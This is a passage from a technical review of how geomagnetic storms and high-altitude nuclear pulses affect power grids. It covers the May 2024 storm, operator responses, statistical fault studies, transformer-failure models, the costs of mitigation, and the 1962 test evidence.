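On 8 and 9 May 2024, at least five clouds headed for the Earth from one group of sunspots. They arrived on 10 May and brought the first G5 conditions since October 2003. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Ground Effects of the 2024 Mother's Day Superstorm* that strong GIC began when the shock struck and continued for about 30 hours.

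*Monitoring Space Weather Effects on the North American Grid* (Olson, 2026) reports a NERC review which found that the North American grid stayed stable and served all its customers. Currents were the highest in NERC's database, which goes back to 2013, and exceeded 90 amperes in transformer neutrals in five of NERC's six regions. Owners reported only five equipment events. Two pieces of voltage-support equipment, one generator and one overvoltage protection device dropped out, and operators deliberately reduced the output of another generator.

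NERC's *May 2024 Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Review Plan* (2024) describes some smaller effects. Several transformers set off alarms for hot oil. Harmonic filters on a 345-kilovolt line in western Canada tripped, and harmonics may also have tripped another line and a capacitor bank. A solar plant and a battery installation had voltage oscillations. The same kinds of problems occurred in 1989, but in 2024 the devices tripped one at a time, and the grid could run without them.

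Measurements of the storm are patchy. An analysis presented to the National Academies found that about 400 American monitors had submitted data, but only about 50 appeared valid on manual inspection. *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025) uses 47 sites. A few dozen sites can show the general level of current but could easily miss the most exposed transformer.

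### How operators responded

NOAA's forecasters called American grid operators six hours before the storm began. Operators scheduled extra generation, cancelled some maintenance to keep more lines available, and watched GIC and equipment more closely, according to a NERC presentation. At a nuclear plant in the northeastern United States, staff cut output when the GIC in the main transformer rose, as their procedures required.

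New Zealand went further and rearranged its grid. After the 2001 failure, Transpower had written a plan for disconnecting lines in the lower South Island. In 2022 it developed a national version with university researchers. Transpower tested proposed disconnections on a simulator of its network, and the researchers calculated the effect on GIC. The national plan disconnects 24 lines and one transformer winding, which shortens the paths along which voltage builds up and steers current away from the most exposed transformers without cutting power to any customers.

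*Implementing Geomagnetically Induced Currents Mitigation During the May 2024 “Gannon” G5 Storm* (Mac Manus, Rodger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first use of Transpower's plan for limiting storm-induced currents in New Zealand's grid. A transformer in Dunedin tripped 23 minutes after the shock arrived, which pushed more current into neighbouring transformers. Transpower then carried out the South Island part of the plan in about ten minutes. NOAA's alert for G5 conditions reached New Zealand 49 minutes after the storm had crossed that threshold. Transpower disconnected lines in the North Island soon afterwards, and customers noticed no disruption at any stage.

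Mac Manus and colleagues then used a model of the grid to estimate the peak current at another transformer in Dunedin under four conditions.

| | Lines disconnected | Normal grid |
|---|---|---|
| Tripped transformer still in service | 51 A | 140 A |
| Tripped transformer out of service | 102 A | 200 A |

The model's case for the real storm gave 102 amperes, close to the measured peak of 99, so the model is reliable at this site. The disconnections halved the current. Nationally, the plan lowered geomagnetically induced current (GIC) at 30 earthed substations by an average of 12 amperes and raised it at 14 by an average of 3. At one southern substation, the model predicted far more current than the instruments recorded, and the researchers have not yet explained why.

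The investigators do not think the storm directly caused the transformer trip. Sulphur from the oil had built up inside the transformer, and they believe a flake of it fell between two contacts and caused a flashover. Without the investigation, anyone reading the log would probably have blamed the storm, because the trip came so soon after the shock.

Other operators mostly relied on vigilance. For *Brace for Impact* (2025), LaNeve, Oughton and colleagues asked 303 operators of power grids, satellites and aircraft what they had done during the recent solar maximum. The 55 that replied had taken 149 protective actions in total. That figure covers all three industries and several storms, and only 50 of the organisations contacted were in the power sector.

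Of the power operators, 96% had made staff more aware of an approaching storm and 29% had cancelled routine maintenance. Only 17% had brought extra generation online in advance, 8% had switched or rearranged lines, and 4% had activated devices that block GIC. None had replaced equipment, but only 17% had tested exposed transformers for dissolved gas afterwards, which is how the damage at Salem was found. Slow damage of the kind suspected in South Africa could therefore have gone unnoticed in 2024.

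### Why little broke

The currents were high by recent standards but low compared with what large transformers can withstand. A neutral current of 90 amperes is 30 amperes per phase, less than half of NERC's threshold for a detailed study. Chen and colleagues found that each component of the geoelectric field at the Boulder observatory in Colorado stayed below 1.1 volts per kilometre. The field in NERC's benchmark storm is about 5.4 volts per kilometre there.

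The field was much stronger in some places. Oughton and colleagues calculated isolated peaks near 12 volts per kilometre in the United States, and from these estimated the storm's return period at 50 to 100 years. Mac Manus and colleagues cite another estimate, of 12.5 years for the storm's magnitude and 41 years for its duration. The first estimate comes from modelled fields at particular places, while the second rates the storm as a whole. Both can be right, but they differ so much that a single return period is a poor guide to the risk to a given grid.

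The formula that adjusts NERC's benchmark storm for latitude may understate the hazard to countries at middle latitudes. Scaled to New Zealand's latitude, the benchmark storm changes the magnetic field by at most about 310 nanotesla per minute. The country's main observatory measured 321 nanotesla per minute in May 2024, in a storm that hardly anyone regards as a once-in-a-century event. The British government's worst case for similar latitudes is 4,000 to 5,000.

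Preparation clearly helped in New Zealand, where the model allows a comparison with how the grid would have fared without it. Nobody has made such a comparison for North America, so it is uncertain whether the extra generation and cancelled maintenance prevented a failure or only added margin to a grid that would have withstood the storm anyway. Olson points out a danger that good luck could hide, which is that GIC can peak at the same moment across a wide area, so voltages can fall in many places at once. NERC considers voltage, rather than heat, the key risk in such storms.

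### The storms of 2025 and 2026

Several G4 storms have followed, and none has done significant damage to a grid. The strongest test came on 11 and 12 November 2025, when people saw aurora as far south as Florida. The US Geological Survey reported only minor disruptions (USGS, 2025). One monitor in the American Midwest recorded one of the region's three highest currents in both that storm and the May 2024 storm. American owners reported no storm-related equipment outages in 2025, according to Olson.

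The European Space Agency (ESA) said that forecasters had accurately estimated the cloud's speed and arrival time, but that the cloud's characteristics made the storm weaker than it could have been. Warning times also varied. According to NOAA's Space Weather Prediction Center (SWPC), American grid operators had nearly 24 hours' notice of a storm in October 2024 but only three to four hours' notice in November 2025. They had six hours' notice of another G4 storm on 19 and 20 January 2026, which NERC particularly appreciated because the storm came during a spell of severe cold.

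### Small disturbances, counted over many years

Large storms are rare, but weaker ones are frequent enough to study statistically. Schrijver and Mitchell (2013), in *Disturbances in the U.S. electric grid associated with geomagnetic activity*, looked for the effects of these storms in 1,216 grid disturbances that American companies reported between 1992 and 2010. The reports ranged from blackouts and voltage reductions to vandalism, and none named space weather as the cause.

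Schrijver and Mitchell ranked every day by how quickly the magnetic field changed at two American observatories. They compared rates of grid disturbances on the most active days with rates on quiet days and on randomly chosen days from the surrounding weeks. Because the days were close together, the season, weather and state of the grid were similar. The table gives the average number of disturbances per day.

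| Most active days | On those days | On quiet days nearby | On random days nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2% (139 days) | 0.230 | 0.058 | 0.136 |
| Top 5% (347 days) | 0.184 | 0.107 | 0.143 |
| Top 10% (694 days) | 0.167 | 0.089 | 0.147 |

The most active tenth of days had about 54 more disturbances than expected from the quiet-day rate, or about 4% of the total. Schrijver and Mitchell put the statistical significance above three standard deviations and got consistent results when they measured activity with the Kp index or solar flares.

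The size of the estimated effect depends on the comparison days. Compared with the random days, the same tenth of days had only about 14 more disturbances, or 1%, which is less than the margin of error. Some of the random days were themselves active, so this comparison understates the effect, while the 4% figure compares active days with the calmest ones available. The study also counts disturbances regardless of size, and the reporting rules changed in 2003. Its counts don't show whether any of the extra disturbances involved a damaged transformer.

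In the Czech study, Švanda and colleagues examined equipment more directly, using maintenance logs from the national grid operator and three distribution companies, each covering 6 to 10 years. They removed entries clearly unrelated to magnetic activity and split the rest into 12 groups by equipment, voltage and company. They then lined up the logs so that every storm began on day zero and averaged the number of faults on the days before and after.

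Overall, the companies recorded about 5% to 10% more faults in the five days after a storm began. Faults on power lines rose within a day. Faults in transformers generally rose two or three days later, a delay that would fit damage that develops slowly.

With 12 sets of logs and several measures of storminess, some apparent effects will arise by chance. Different people kept the logs in varying detail, and the analysis used only the dates, so a trivial fault counted as much as a serious one. Many of the lines ran at 22 kilovolts or less and were probably too short to carry much GIC, so storms would have to affect them indirectly, for example through harmonics from the transmission grid. The companies also required their names and the calendar dates to be disguised, which makes the result hard for others to check.

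Based on these studies, ordinary storms probably cause a small share of grid faults. The studies can't be used to predict the effects of an extreme storm, because faults may not rise in proportion to a storm's strength. Relays trip at fixed settings and transformers saturate abruptly, so a grid can get through one storm with a few faults and collapse in another that is only somewhat stronger.

### No modern grid has met a storm like 1859

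The largest storms in this record were much weaker than the ones planners worry about. Mac Manus and colleagues estimate that the May 2024 storm was about a tenth as strong as their extreme scenario for New Zealand. If GIC rose in proportion, the 113 amperes measured in Dunedin would become more than 1,100, or about 375 per phase. That is five times NERC's threshold and far more than engineers have injected in any test. The US Geological Survey warns that a storm as large as the one in 1859 could disrupt power transmission across the United States, especially in the Midwest and on the East Coast.

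Grids have also changed since the storms that damaged them. Hydro-Québec's compensators would now stay connected through currents that tripped them in 1989. This makes another quick collapse less likely, but the quick collapse in 1989 may have protected the company's transformers.

Thirty-seven years without a repeat of the 1989 storm is weak evidence that the danger has passed, because a storm with a 100-year return period has only about a 31% chance of occurring in that time. In July 2012 the Sun threw off a cloud that narrowly missed the Earth, and Mac Manus and colleagues compare it to the one in 1859.

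## Computer models of a once-in-a-century storm

No modern grid has been through a storm like the one in 1859, so estimates of its effects come from computer models. A modeller has to work out how strong the storm would be, how much current it would drive through each transformer, how many transformers would fail at that current, and who would then lose power. Engineers understand the current fairly well, but they know much less about the strength of a storm nobody has measured and the point at which a transformer fails.

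### Stretching a short record

The Coupled Space Weather Impact Model (C-SWIM), which Oughton and colleagues published in AGU Advances in 2026, covers all of these steps for the United States. Its magnetic record runs from 1985 to 2024 and contains 92 storms above a set strength. For each storm, the researchers calculated the peak geoelectric field at every site where geophysicists had surveyed how the ground conducts electricity. They then fitted a lognormal curve to the peaks at each site. This curve is a standard shape for quantities that are usually small and occasionally very large.

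The record has about 2.4 such storms a year, so a 100-year storm is the strongest of roughly 236, and a 250-year storm is the strongest of roughly 590. A sample of 92 is unlikely to include either, so the estimate depends on the far end of the fitted curve. The researchers resampled the 92 storms to measure how much the estimate depends on which storms happened to occur, but resampling can't show whether the most extreme storms follow a lognormal curve.

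At the worst site, the fitted field reaches about 25 volts per kilometre in a 100-year storm and 32 in a 250-year storm. These figures come from the sites with the most resistive rock. C-SWIM applies every site's peak at the same moment, which overstates the hazard because the strongest fields in a real storm occur at different places at different times.

NERC's benchmark storm, which American utilities must plan for, is much milder. It has a peak of 8 volts per kilometre at 60° geomagnetic latitude, over resistive rock like Québec's. A utility multiplies this by one factor for its own rock and another for its latitude:

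α = 0.001 × e^(0.115 × L)

L is the geomagnetic latitude in degrees. The factor is about 1 at 60°, 0.56 at 55° and 0.31 at 50°.

Much of the gap between the two comes from averaging. NERC derived its peak from fields averaged over areas hundreds of kilometres across, because a strong local peak adds little to the current in a long line, as the Irish simulations showed. Critics replied that averaging hides the local peaks, where transformers are most likely to fail. In 2016 the federal energy regulator told NERC not to rely on averaged data alone, and NERC added a supplementary event with a local peak of 12 volts per kilometre, still less than half of C-SWIM's worst 100-year figure.

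### Does the Earth's response have a ceiling?

For decades, measurements suggested that the Earth's response to a storm has an upper limit. The polar cap index, which scientists calculate from magnetometers near the poles, rises in proportion to the solar wind's electric field when that field is weak, but levels off when the field is strong. Theorists have proposed ten explanations for this saturation.

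Sivadas, Sibeck and colleagues (2022), in *Regression to the Mean can Explain Saturation of Geomagnetic Storms*, argue that the apparent ceiling on the effects of solar storms is an illusion. Nature published the final version in 2026, and NASA, where Sivadas works, announced that these effects may have no limit. Their argument starts with the spacecraft that measure the solar wind some distance from the Earth. The wind changes on the way, so a reading is only a rough guide to what arrives.

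A made-up example shows why random errors don't cancel out. Suppose the solar wind at the Earth has a strength of 10 for 100 hours and 20 for 10 hours, and the Earth's response equals the strength. Because of errors, the spacecraft reads 20 during 20 of the weaker hours and only 6 of the stronger ones. The average response over those 26 hours is 12.3, because the true strength was 10 in most of them. On a plot of response against readings, the Earth's response would appear to level off, although it is exactly proportional to the true strength.

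To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers compared the distant readings with measurements by spacecraft much closer to the Earth. The typical error was at least 30%. After they corrected for it, the polar cap index rose linearly with the solar wind's electric field up to 15 millivolts per metre, and there were too few data to tell what happens above that. The response of the westward auroral electrojet, a current in the upper atmosphere that drives magnetic changes at the ground, also became linear. If the linear trend continues to about 25 millivolts per metre, the impact at that field strength would be twice what scientists had thought.

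Two of the journal's three referees were satisfied. The third, whose reports appear in Nature's *Peer Review File* (2026), objected that reproducing the levelling-off is necessary but not sufficient to show that measurement error causes it. The solar wind also changes systematically as it crosses the shock wave in front of the Earth's magnetic field, and the referee was concerned that the error model had counted some of these changes as random error. The final paper says the error model is robust to changes in its inputs, but that saturation at strengths nobody has observed remains possible. Sarah Vines of the Southwest Research Institute, quoted in Physics Today's *Geomagnetic storms could get worse than we thought* (2026), thinks the older models of saturation may still contain relevant physics.

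The finding matters less for grid models than the headlines suggest. C-SWIM and the NERC benchmark start from magnetic measurements on the ground, so neither uses the relationship that Sivadas and colleagues corrected, and there is no reason to double the models' results. The correction also implies that the most extreme solar wind reaches the Earth less often than measurements taken far from the planet suggest. It matters most to anyone who calculates the effects of an eruption on the Sun using a formula with a ceiling. Öztürk, a co-author at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, concludes in an article by the university's Geophysical Institute that power grids face a greater risk from an extreme event than scientists had believed, but the paper did not model a grid.

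### Hundreds of damaged transformers, or a voltage collapse?

The most influential estimate of transformer losses came from Metatech, a consultancy working for a US government laboratory. Kappenman (2010), in *Geomagnetic Storms and Their Impacts on the U.S. Power Grid*, modelled the American grid at 345 kilovolts and above and compared the simulated currents with those measured in four storms between 1991 and 1994. To create a more extreme case, Kappenman shifted the magnetic disturbance of a July 1982 storm 120 degrees in longitude and extended it 5 or 10 degrees further south over North America.

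In one scenario, which Kappenman treated as a 1-in-30-year event, the magnetic field changes by 2,400 nanotesla per minute. About 216 transformers would receive a larger cumulative dose of geomagnetically induced current than the Salem nuclear plant's transformer did in March 1989. In a harsher scenario, the field changes twice as fast, and Kappenman identified at-risk transformers using thresholds of 30 and 90 amperes per phase.

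The estimate therefore relies heavily on one damaged transformer. A storm seriously damaged the transformer at Salem, but other designs might withstand the same exposure. The Norwegian and Finnish transformers withstood 67 amperes per phase, more than twice Kappenman's lower threshold, but the old transformer in Dunedin failed at about 33 amperes per phase. ABB's engineers put 198 transformers in their high-risk group, close to Kappenman's 216. The two sides may disagree less about which transformers are exposed than about how many of them would be destroyed.

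In its 2012 assessment, *Effects of Geomagnetic Disturbances on the Bulk Power System*, NERC concluded instead that the most likely worst outcome of a severe storm is voltage collapse, which would shut the grid down before most transformers overheated. NERC expected damage mainly in transformers that were old, in poor condition or of a vulnerable design.

Kappenman also expected blackouts, and mapped large regions where a 100-year storm could collapse the grid. The main question is how long transformers would carry heavy GIC before the grid went down. A collapse within minutes would support NERC. Kappenman's case would be stronger if operators kept the grid running for hours or restarted it during the storm. Both sides also have an interest in the answer. Utilities, whose staff contribute much of NERC's expertise, would have to pay for protection if Kappenman were right. A consultancy that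 studies extreme threats has less reason to play them down.

### From a storm to a failed substation

C-SWIM quantifies overheating, one side of this dispute, but leaves out voltage collapse. The researchers used public data to map 10,464 substations and 16,256 transmission lines, all at 161 kilovolts or more. They added up the geoelectric field along each line to get its voltage, then solved the network as a direct-current circuit to find the current at each substation.

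A transformer's heating depends on the current in all its windings, not just on the current that reaches the ground. C-SWIM therefore calculates an effective current per phase:

I = I_H + (I_N/3 − I_H) × V_X/V_H

I_H is the current per phase in the high-voltage winding, I_N is the total current in the neutral, and V_X/V_H is the ratio of the lower voltage to the higher one. If I_H is 100 amperes, I_N is 60 amperes and the lower voltage is half the higher, the effective current is 60 amperes per phase. This is three times the 20 amperes per phase calculated from the neutral current alone, because most of the current passes through to the lower-voltage lines.

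Utilities don't publish which transformers they have at each site, so the researchers inferred a likely type from the voltages at each substation. They then ran 2,000 simulations that randomly varied the type, the number of units (from one to three) and the resistance of the connection to earth. The spread of results shows that the missing data matter, since small changes in configuration, earthing or age could significantly change the failure probability at a single site.

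The fragility curve then converts current into a probability of failure:

P = Φ[(ln I − ln θ) / β]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, θ is the current at which half the transformers fail, and β sets how gradually the risk rises around that point. C-SWIM sets θ at 75 amperes for a new transformer, reduces it by up to 40% with age, and samples β between 0.25 and 0.50. It assumes that 55% of transformers are at least 33 years old, a figure based on smaller distribution transformers. The table shows the formula's results at the two extremes of age, before the model randomly varies each current by up to 40% in either direction.

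| GIC per phase (amperes) | New transformer (θ = 75) | Most aged transformer (θ = 45) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0–3% | 5–21% |
| 50 | 5–21% | 58–66% |
| 75 | 50% | 85–98% |
| 100 | 72–88% | 94% to nearly 100% |

The choice of 75 amperes is the weakest point in the model. NERC uses that figure as the threshold for starting a heating study, not as an estimate of when transformers fail. At 67 amperes per phase, which the new Norwegian transformers withstood for 20 minutes or more, the formula gives a new transformer a 32% to 41% chance of failure. A heavily loaded transformer would fare worse than those did, but a 50% chance of failure at 75 amperes is a pessimistic assumption for a transformer in good condition.

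Oughton and colleagues define failure as either a malfunction of the transformer or an unnecessary trip by its protection system. The curve doesn't distinguish between the two, although a tripped relay can take a substation out of service for an hour and a burnt winding for a year or more.

### The cost of a 250-year storm

In the last stage, C-SWIM assigns every place to its nearest substation. If that substation fails, the model treats everyone in the area as losing power, and an economic model adds the losses of the businesses that trade with them. According to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the published results for a 100-year storm are 3.5 million people and 91,000 businesses without power, costing $1.22 billion a day. For a 250-year storm, Verma and colleagues quote 5.1 million people, 135,000 businesses and $1.81 billion a day, with a 95% confidence interval of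 $1.65 billion to $1.96 billion.

That interval understates the uncertainty. In a draft circulated for peer review, Oughton and colleagues estimated the cost of the same storm at $2.04 billion a day, which is outside the published range. The interval accounts for uncertainty about the model's inputs but, according to the researchers, not about the storm scenario or the future grid.

The researchers call their total a lower bound because it counts only overheating and omits voltage collapse, cascading failures and the cost of restoration. These omitted effects are large. The 5.1 million people are about 1.5% of the US population, whereas Oughton's earlier work, which assumed the size of the blackout instead of calculating it, looked at outages affecting 8% to 66% of the population and costing $6.2 billion to $41.5 billion a day. But the number of overheated transformers is not a lower bound,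 because the simultaneous peaks, the 75-ampere midpoint and the assumption that operators can't supply an area from any other substation all push it up.

The model is also of little use for studying AI computing. It doesn't include backup generators at data centres, and it divides each county's output within a sector according to the number of business establishments, so a data-centre campus counts for no more than a small office in the same sector.

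### Checking the model against May 2024

Oughton and colleagues tested C-SWIM against currents that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large federal utility, measured in the May 2024 storm. The correlation between simulated and measured currents ranged from 0.02 at the worst site to 0.70 at the best. Prediction efficiency ranged from −15.86 to 0.48, where 1 is a perfect forecast and a negative value is worse than using the average of the measurements. The model best reproduced slow variations, which matter most for transformer heating, but it underestimated short peaks.

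C-SWIM is better at describing regions than at identifying which substation will fail. Even its regional averages correlated only loosely with measurements, at 0.42 across squares 200 kilometres wide.

In a more direct test, Verma and colleagues in 2026 rebuilt the grid part of the model for Virginia and the surrounding region, with 2,624 substations and 4,586 lines at 230 kilovolts or more. Virginia's geology is unusually varied. An earlier survey of the northeastern United States found both the highest and the lowest 100-year fields at sites in the state, because the Appalachians are resistive and the coastal plain is conductive. The table gives the estimates for Virginia alone.

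| Storm | Total loss per day | People at risk | Businesses at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-year | $145.5 million | 339,000 | 7,500 |
| 150-year | $181.8 million | 423,000 | 9,400 |
| 200-year | $208.7 million | 485,000 | 10,900 |
| 250-year | $230.6 million | 535,000 | 12,000 |
| May 2024 | $137.8 million | 323,000 | 6,400 |

The last row covers a real storm that cut off no customers, and utilities reported no failed transformers. The model puts 323,000 Virginians at risk of losing power in that storm, so it is probably too pessimistic about transformers, and its figure for a 100-year storm is only 5% higher. Operators' preparations may explain a little of the gap between the model and what happened.

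The Virginia version also estimates the current more crudely, using a third of the neutral current instead of the effective current in its fragility calculation. In the example above, this would give 20 amperes per phase, compared with 60 in the national model. This shortcut can understate the current, so the excess in the May 2024 result probably comes from elsewhere, most likely the fragility curve.

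### A different rule for failure

Another research group replaced the fragility curve with a temperature limit and found far less damage. Rivers, Gajewski and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms*, work for ALLFED, a non-profit organisation that studies global food catastrophes. They used EPRI's heating data for 42 transformer designs and calculated the temperature of the tie plate like this:

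T = T* × (1 − e^(−t/τ)) + 90 °C

T* is the temperature rise the plate would eventually reach at a given GIC, t is how long the current lasts, τ sets how quickly the plate heats, and 90 °C is the assumed temperature of the oil. A transformer fails above 180 °C if it is under 25 years old, above 160 °C if it is between 25 and 40, and above 140 °C if it is older. A substation loses power for months or longer if more than a third of its transformers fail, because utilities have often kept one spare for each set of three single-phase units.

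Rivers and colleagues calculate that a 1-in-10,000-year storm would cause long-term power loss for 7.4 million people in Europe and 4.1 million in North America, about 1% of each population. In C-SWIM, a storm 40 times more common leaves 5.1 million people without power in the United States alone. The difference shows how much the results depend on the failure rule, although Rivers and colleagues also used a smoother map of the geoelectric field, which hides local peaks.

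The researchers acknowledge serious weaknesses in the study. They took their storm record from a single magnetic station in California and scaled it to the rest of the world. Journal reviewers warned that results for specific regions could be wrong by orders of magnitude and that a few decades of data can't support a 10,000-year estimate. The researchers lacked the resources to revise the work, so they released it with a summary of the criticisms. They still think a complete global power outage is impossible under their assumptions, but they did not model cascading failures.

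### Switching, islanding and blocking devices

Models can also estimate how much protection would help. Verma and colleagues tested protective islanding, in which operators cut a small area off from the grid and leave it without power for a few hours. This protects the transformers inside the area and changes the currents outside it. The researchers wrote three algorithms to choose the area and tested each algorithm's choice on nine hypothetical storms and three real ones.

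The first algorithm picked substations central to the network. Cutting them off made losses worse in 10 of the 12 storms because the current moved to other transformers. The second algorithm accounted for this shift in a simplified way. It reduced losses in all nine hypothetical storms but increased them in all three real ones, by up to $400 million after costs in the May 2024 storm. The last algorithm recalculated the currents for the real storms and chose a single substation with four lines. Cutting it off reduced losses in all 12 storms.

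The estimated benefit of islanding was up to 17,300 times its cost, but this ratio depends on several generous assumptions. The researchers estimated that islanding would avoid $9.69 million of losses a day in the May 2024 storm, then multiplied this by 365 days, their assumed time for replacing a transformer. Of the $204,000 cost, $200,000 was an assumed charge for opening and closing the lines. If power came back after a week, the ratio would fall to about 330. A larger problem is that the calculation includes $3.5 billion of avoided losses from a storm that didn't cut off any customers.

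The researchers used the three real storms to choose the substation, so testing it on those storms proves little. They also did not check whether the remaining grid could carry its normal load with the lines disconnected. The first two algorithms' failures are more informative, because they show that disconnecting the wrong lines can do more harm than disconnecting none.

*Assessing the economic benefits of space weather mitigation investment decisions* (Oughton, Renton and colleagues, 2025) estimates the losses from a solar storm in New Zealand. The grid operator, Transpower, helped to design the scenarios and supplied data on its network. The paper assumes that operators or relays disconnect exposed transformers before they are destroyed, so that power returns within six days. A three-day national blackout followed by three days of restoration would cost NZ$1.75 billion to NZ$3.58 billion,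 depending on the economic method. A more targeted scenario disconnects only the substations that would carry more than 500 amperes of GIC. The table compares ways of reducing the loss in that scenario.

| Protection | Cost (NZ$ million) | Remaining loss (NZ$ billion) | Loss avoided per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.74–1.48 | n/a |
| Switching lines | 0.25 | 0.74–1.47 | 28–55 |
| Switching and islanding | 0.5 | 0.65–1.32 | 181–330 |
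| The same, with 12 blocking devices | 24.75 | 0.34–0.63 | 17–34 |
| The same, with 34 blocking devices | 68.75 | 0.24–0.48 | 7–15 |

Islanding has a different meaning here because the isolated area keeps its power. A hydroelectric station would feed an aluminium smelter directly, separate from the rest of the grid. If the smelter lost power for about four hours, the metal in its pots would solidify, causing perhaps NZ$500 million of damage that the table doesn't include.

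Switching reduces the loss only a little in this scenario, although it halved the current at an exposed transformer in May 2024. This is probably because a substation in the model fails completely above 500 amperes, so a reduction that leaves the current above that limit does not prevent the failure. Blocking devices, which stop GIC from flowing through a transformer's neutral, reduce the loss most. Part of their advantage comes from an assumption that restoration would also be faster.

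These ratios assume that the extreme storm happens. A device that lasts 40 years has about a 33% chance of encountering a 100-year storm, and accounting for that chance would reduce the 7-to-1 ratio for 34 devices to a little over 2 to 1. The 22 devices added in the last row avoid only about NZ$2 to NZ$3.40 of loss for each extra dollar spent, or roughly 70 cents to NZ$1.10 after the same adjustment. The case for switching plans and a first set of blocking devices is therefore strong, but the case for the second set depends on how rare the storm is and on losses that the study left out, such as those at the smelter.

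### Warnings less than an hour ahead

Switching and islanding work only if operators know when to act. Transpower took about ten minutes to carry out the South Island part of its plan in May 2024, so even a 30-minute warning could be enough if it identified which transformers would be in danger. NOAA's alerts describe the whole planet, and a forecast for one transformer needs more specific information.

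The simplest method uses past measurements to relate the current at a transformer to the northward and eastward parts of the geoelectric field:

GIC = a × E_north + b × E_east

Engineers can fit a and b for each transformer and calculate the result almost instantly. But a and b become unreliable once the network changes, for example when an operator starts disconnecting lines. In C-SWIM's tests, a related shortcut gave lower values than the full circuit calculation for the regions with the strongest currents.

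Machine learning can link solar-wind readings to conditions on the ground without a complete physical model. In September 2026, Microsoft presented warnings based on this approach, with a lead time of 30 to 60 minutes. The STFC's *Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (2026), a British reference document, lists better forecasting as a way to reduce the damage but notes that it poses significant scientific challenges.

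Sivadas and colleagues urge caution with machine-learning models because the models probably learn the same bias that created the apparent ceiling. This may do no harm when forecasting the average response. In the made-up example above, 12.3 is the best guess when the spacecraft reads 20. But in the hours when the reading is right, the response is 20, more than 60% above the forecast, and a grid is most likely to fail in those hours. An operator deciding whether to disconnect lines therefore needs the upper end of the forecast's range as well as its best guess.

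## Tests and simulations of a high-altitude nuclear pulse

Solar storms are frequent enough for engineers to check their models against measurements, but nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon high above the Earth since 1962. The evidence about HEMP therefore consists of scattered reports from the tests of that era, laboratory experiments on single devices, and simulations. From this evidence, EPRI concludes that a HEMP could black out several American states. The EMP Commission, a panel of experts that the US Congress set up in 2001, warned of much wider and longer blackouts.

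### Streetlights in Hawaii and cables in Kazakhstan

In July 1962, the United States carried out the Starfish Prime nuclear test over the Pacific, about 1,400 kilometres from Honolulu. Streetlights on the island of Oahu went out at the moment of the explosion. Writers on EMP have cited the outage ever since, usually without explaining what broke. Vittitoe (1989) reconstructed the event for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, in *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?*

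Honolulu wired its lamps in series, so the same current ran through every lamp in a string. In some areas a transformer fed each loop of about 20 lamps, and a fuse called a disk cutout bridged the transformer's output. The cutout was two lead disks with a thin plastic washer between them. If a wire in the loop broke, the voltage rose until it burned through the washer, and the current then bypassed the loop. On the night of the test, the pulse built up enough voltage along the wires to burn through the washers of about 30 loops, whose lamps went dark. Nothing else in the lighting system failed. Crews normally repaired a burnt cutout by filing the disks and putting them back with their washers.

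The failed lights were about 1% of the total, but a severe storm typically knocked out only about four strings. Vittitoe calculated the voltage on one loop that failed and found it was right at the threshold for burning through a washer. The voltage depended on the angle between the street and the incoming pulse, which would explain why most loops survived.

*Effect of the Fast Nuclear Electromagnetic Pulse on the Electric Power Grid*, by EPRI researcher Rabinowitz, draws a more dismissive conclusion from the same facts. It argues that a pulse can't be very potent if it barely affected an antiquated system that often failed by itself. Hawaii's electricity company reported no broken power lines or opened circuit breakers, and telephones, radio and television kept working. But Hawaii was a long way from the explosion, and the pulse weakens with distance, so light damage there is weak evidence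 about places much closer.

The accounts also conflict. Idaho National Laboratory's *Strategies, Protections, and Mitigations for the Electric Grid from Electromagnetic Pulse Effects* (2016) lists tripped circuit breakers and a damaged telecommunications relay station among the effects in Hawaii. The surviving records are not detailed enough to determine which account is right.

Soviet tests over Kazakhstan in the same period did more harm, probably because long lines ran beneath them. They damaged overhead and buried cables, burned out surge arresters, blew fuses and caused power supplies to fail. One buried cable suffered damage 600 kilometres away. Soil weakens a fast pulse much more than a slow one, so the slow E3 part of the pulse may have caused some of the damage to buried cables.

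### Why so few data survive

Few people measured what happened to civilian equipment in 1962, and Idaho National Laboratory found that most of the surviving information consists of observations made without instruments to record the pulse or how it travelled through a network. Honolulu kept its streetlight records for ten years or less. John Mattox of Stanford University went to Hawaii in the 1980s to collect evidence for an American Physical Society study of EMP. His main sources were two people who in 1962 had been a foreman in Honolulu's streetlight department and an engineer working in sales for an electrical supplier. Vittitoe's reconstruction later drew on Mattox's findings.

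The US military ran many more experiments during the Cold War, using simulators on the ground, to find out whether hardened bunkers and weapons would keep working. Few of those results apply to a substation, and many are hard to obtain. Grid equipment has also changed since 1962, when it used mechanical relays and very few semiconductors. Modern relays are small computers with chips that a much weaker surge can upset.

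Later tests on power equipment are patchy. According to a 1998 summary, Russian engineers applied pulses to 110-kilovolt lines and saw sparks jump across insulators, porcelain break and the low-voltage windings of transformers fail. In another test, pulses of 250 to 300 kilovolts punctured the insulation inside some distribution transformers that had no surge arresters. Most experimenters worked on equipment that was switched off, where a spark across an insulator goes out by itself. On a live line, the grid's current can keep feeding the arc.

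### The EMP Commission's case

The EMP Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008) describes how a pulse lasting minutes could cause a far longer blackout. E1 reaches a very wide area almost at once and disables protective relays, "not uniformly but in statistically very significant numbers". The sudden loss of so many devices makes the grid collapse, which sends surges through whatever is still connected. Relays would normally protect large transformers by disconnecting them, but many of them no longer work. E3 then drives GIC through the same transformers. If enough transformers fail, the length of the blackout depends on how fast manufacturers can replace them.

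The Commission's own evidence came mainly from relay tests it sponsored and Soviet measurements it obtained from two of the 1962 tests. In the relay tests, injected surges of about 3 to 5 kilovolts upset or damaged the devices. The Commission used the Soviet measurements to estimate that E3 could realistically reach 85 volts per kilometre in the continental United States. The Defense Department declassified that work in 2018.

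The mechanism is plausible at every step, and it explains why the phases together could do more harm than any one alone. The size of the effect is unclear, because a "statistically very significant" number of relays could mean one in twenty or one in two, and the outcome would be very different. Nobody has tested the whole sequence on a live grid, even a small one. The EMP Commission's *Executive Report on Assessing the Threat from EMP* (2018) says that the Commission could not complete everything Congress had asked for, but that it is confident in the work it did produce.

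### How many transformers would E3 overheat?

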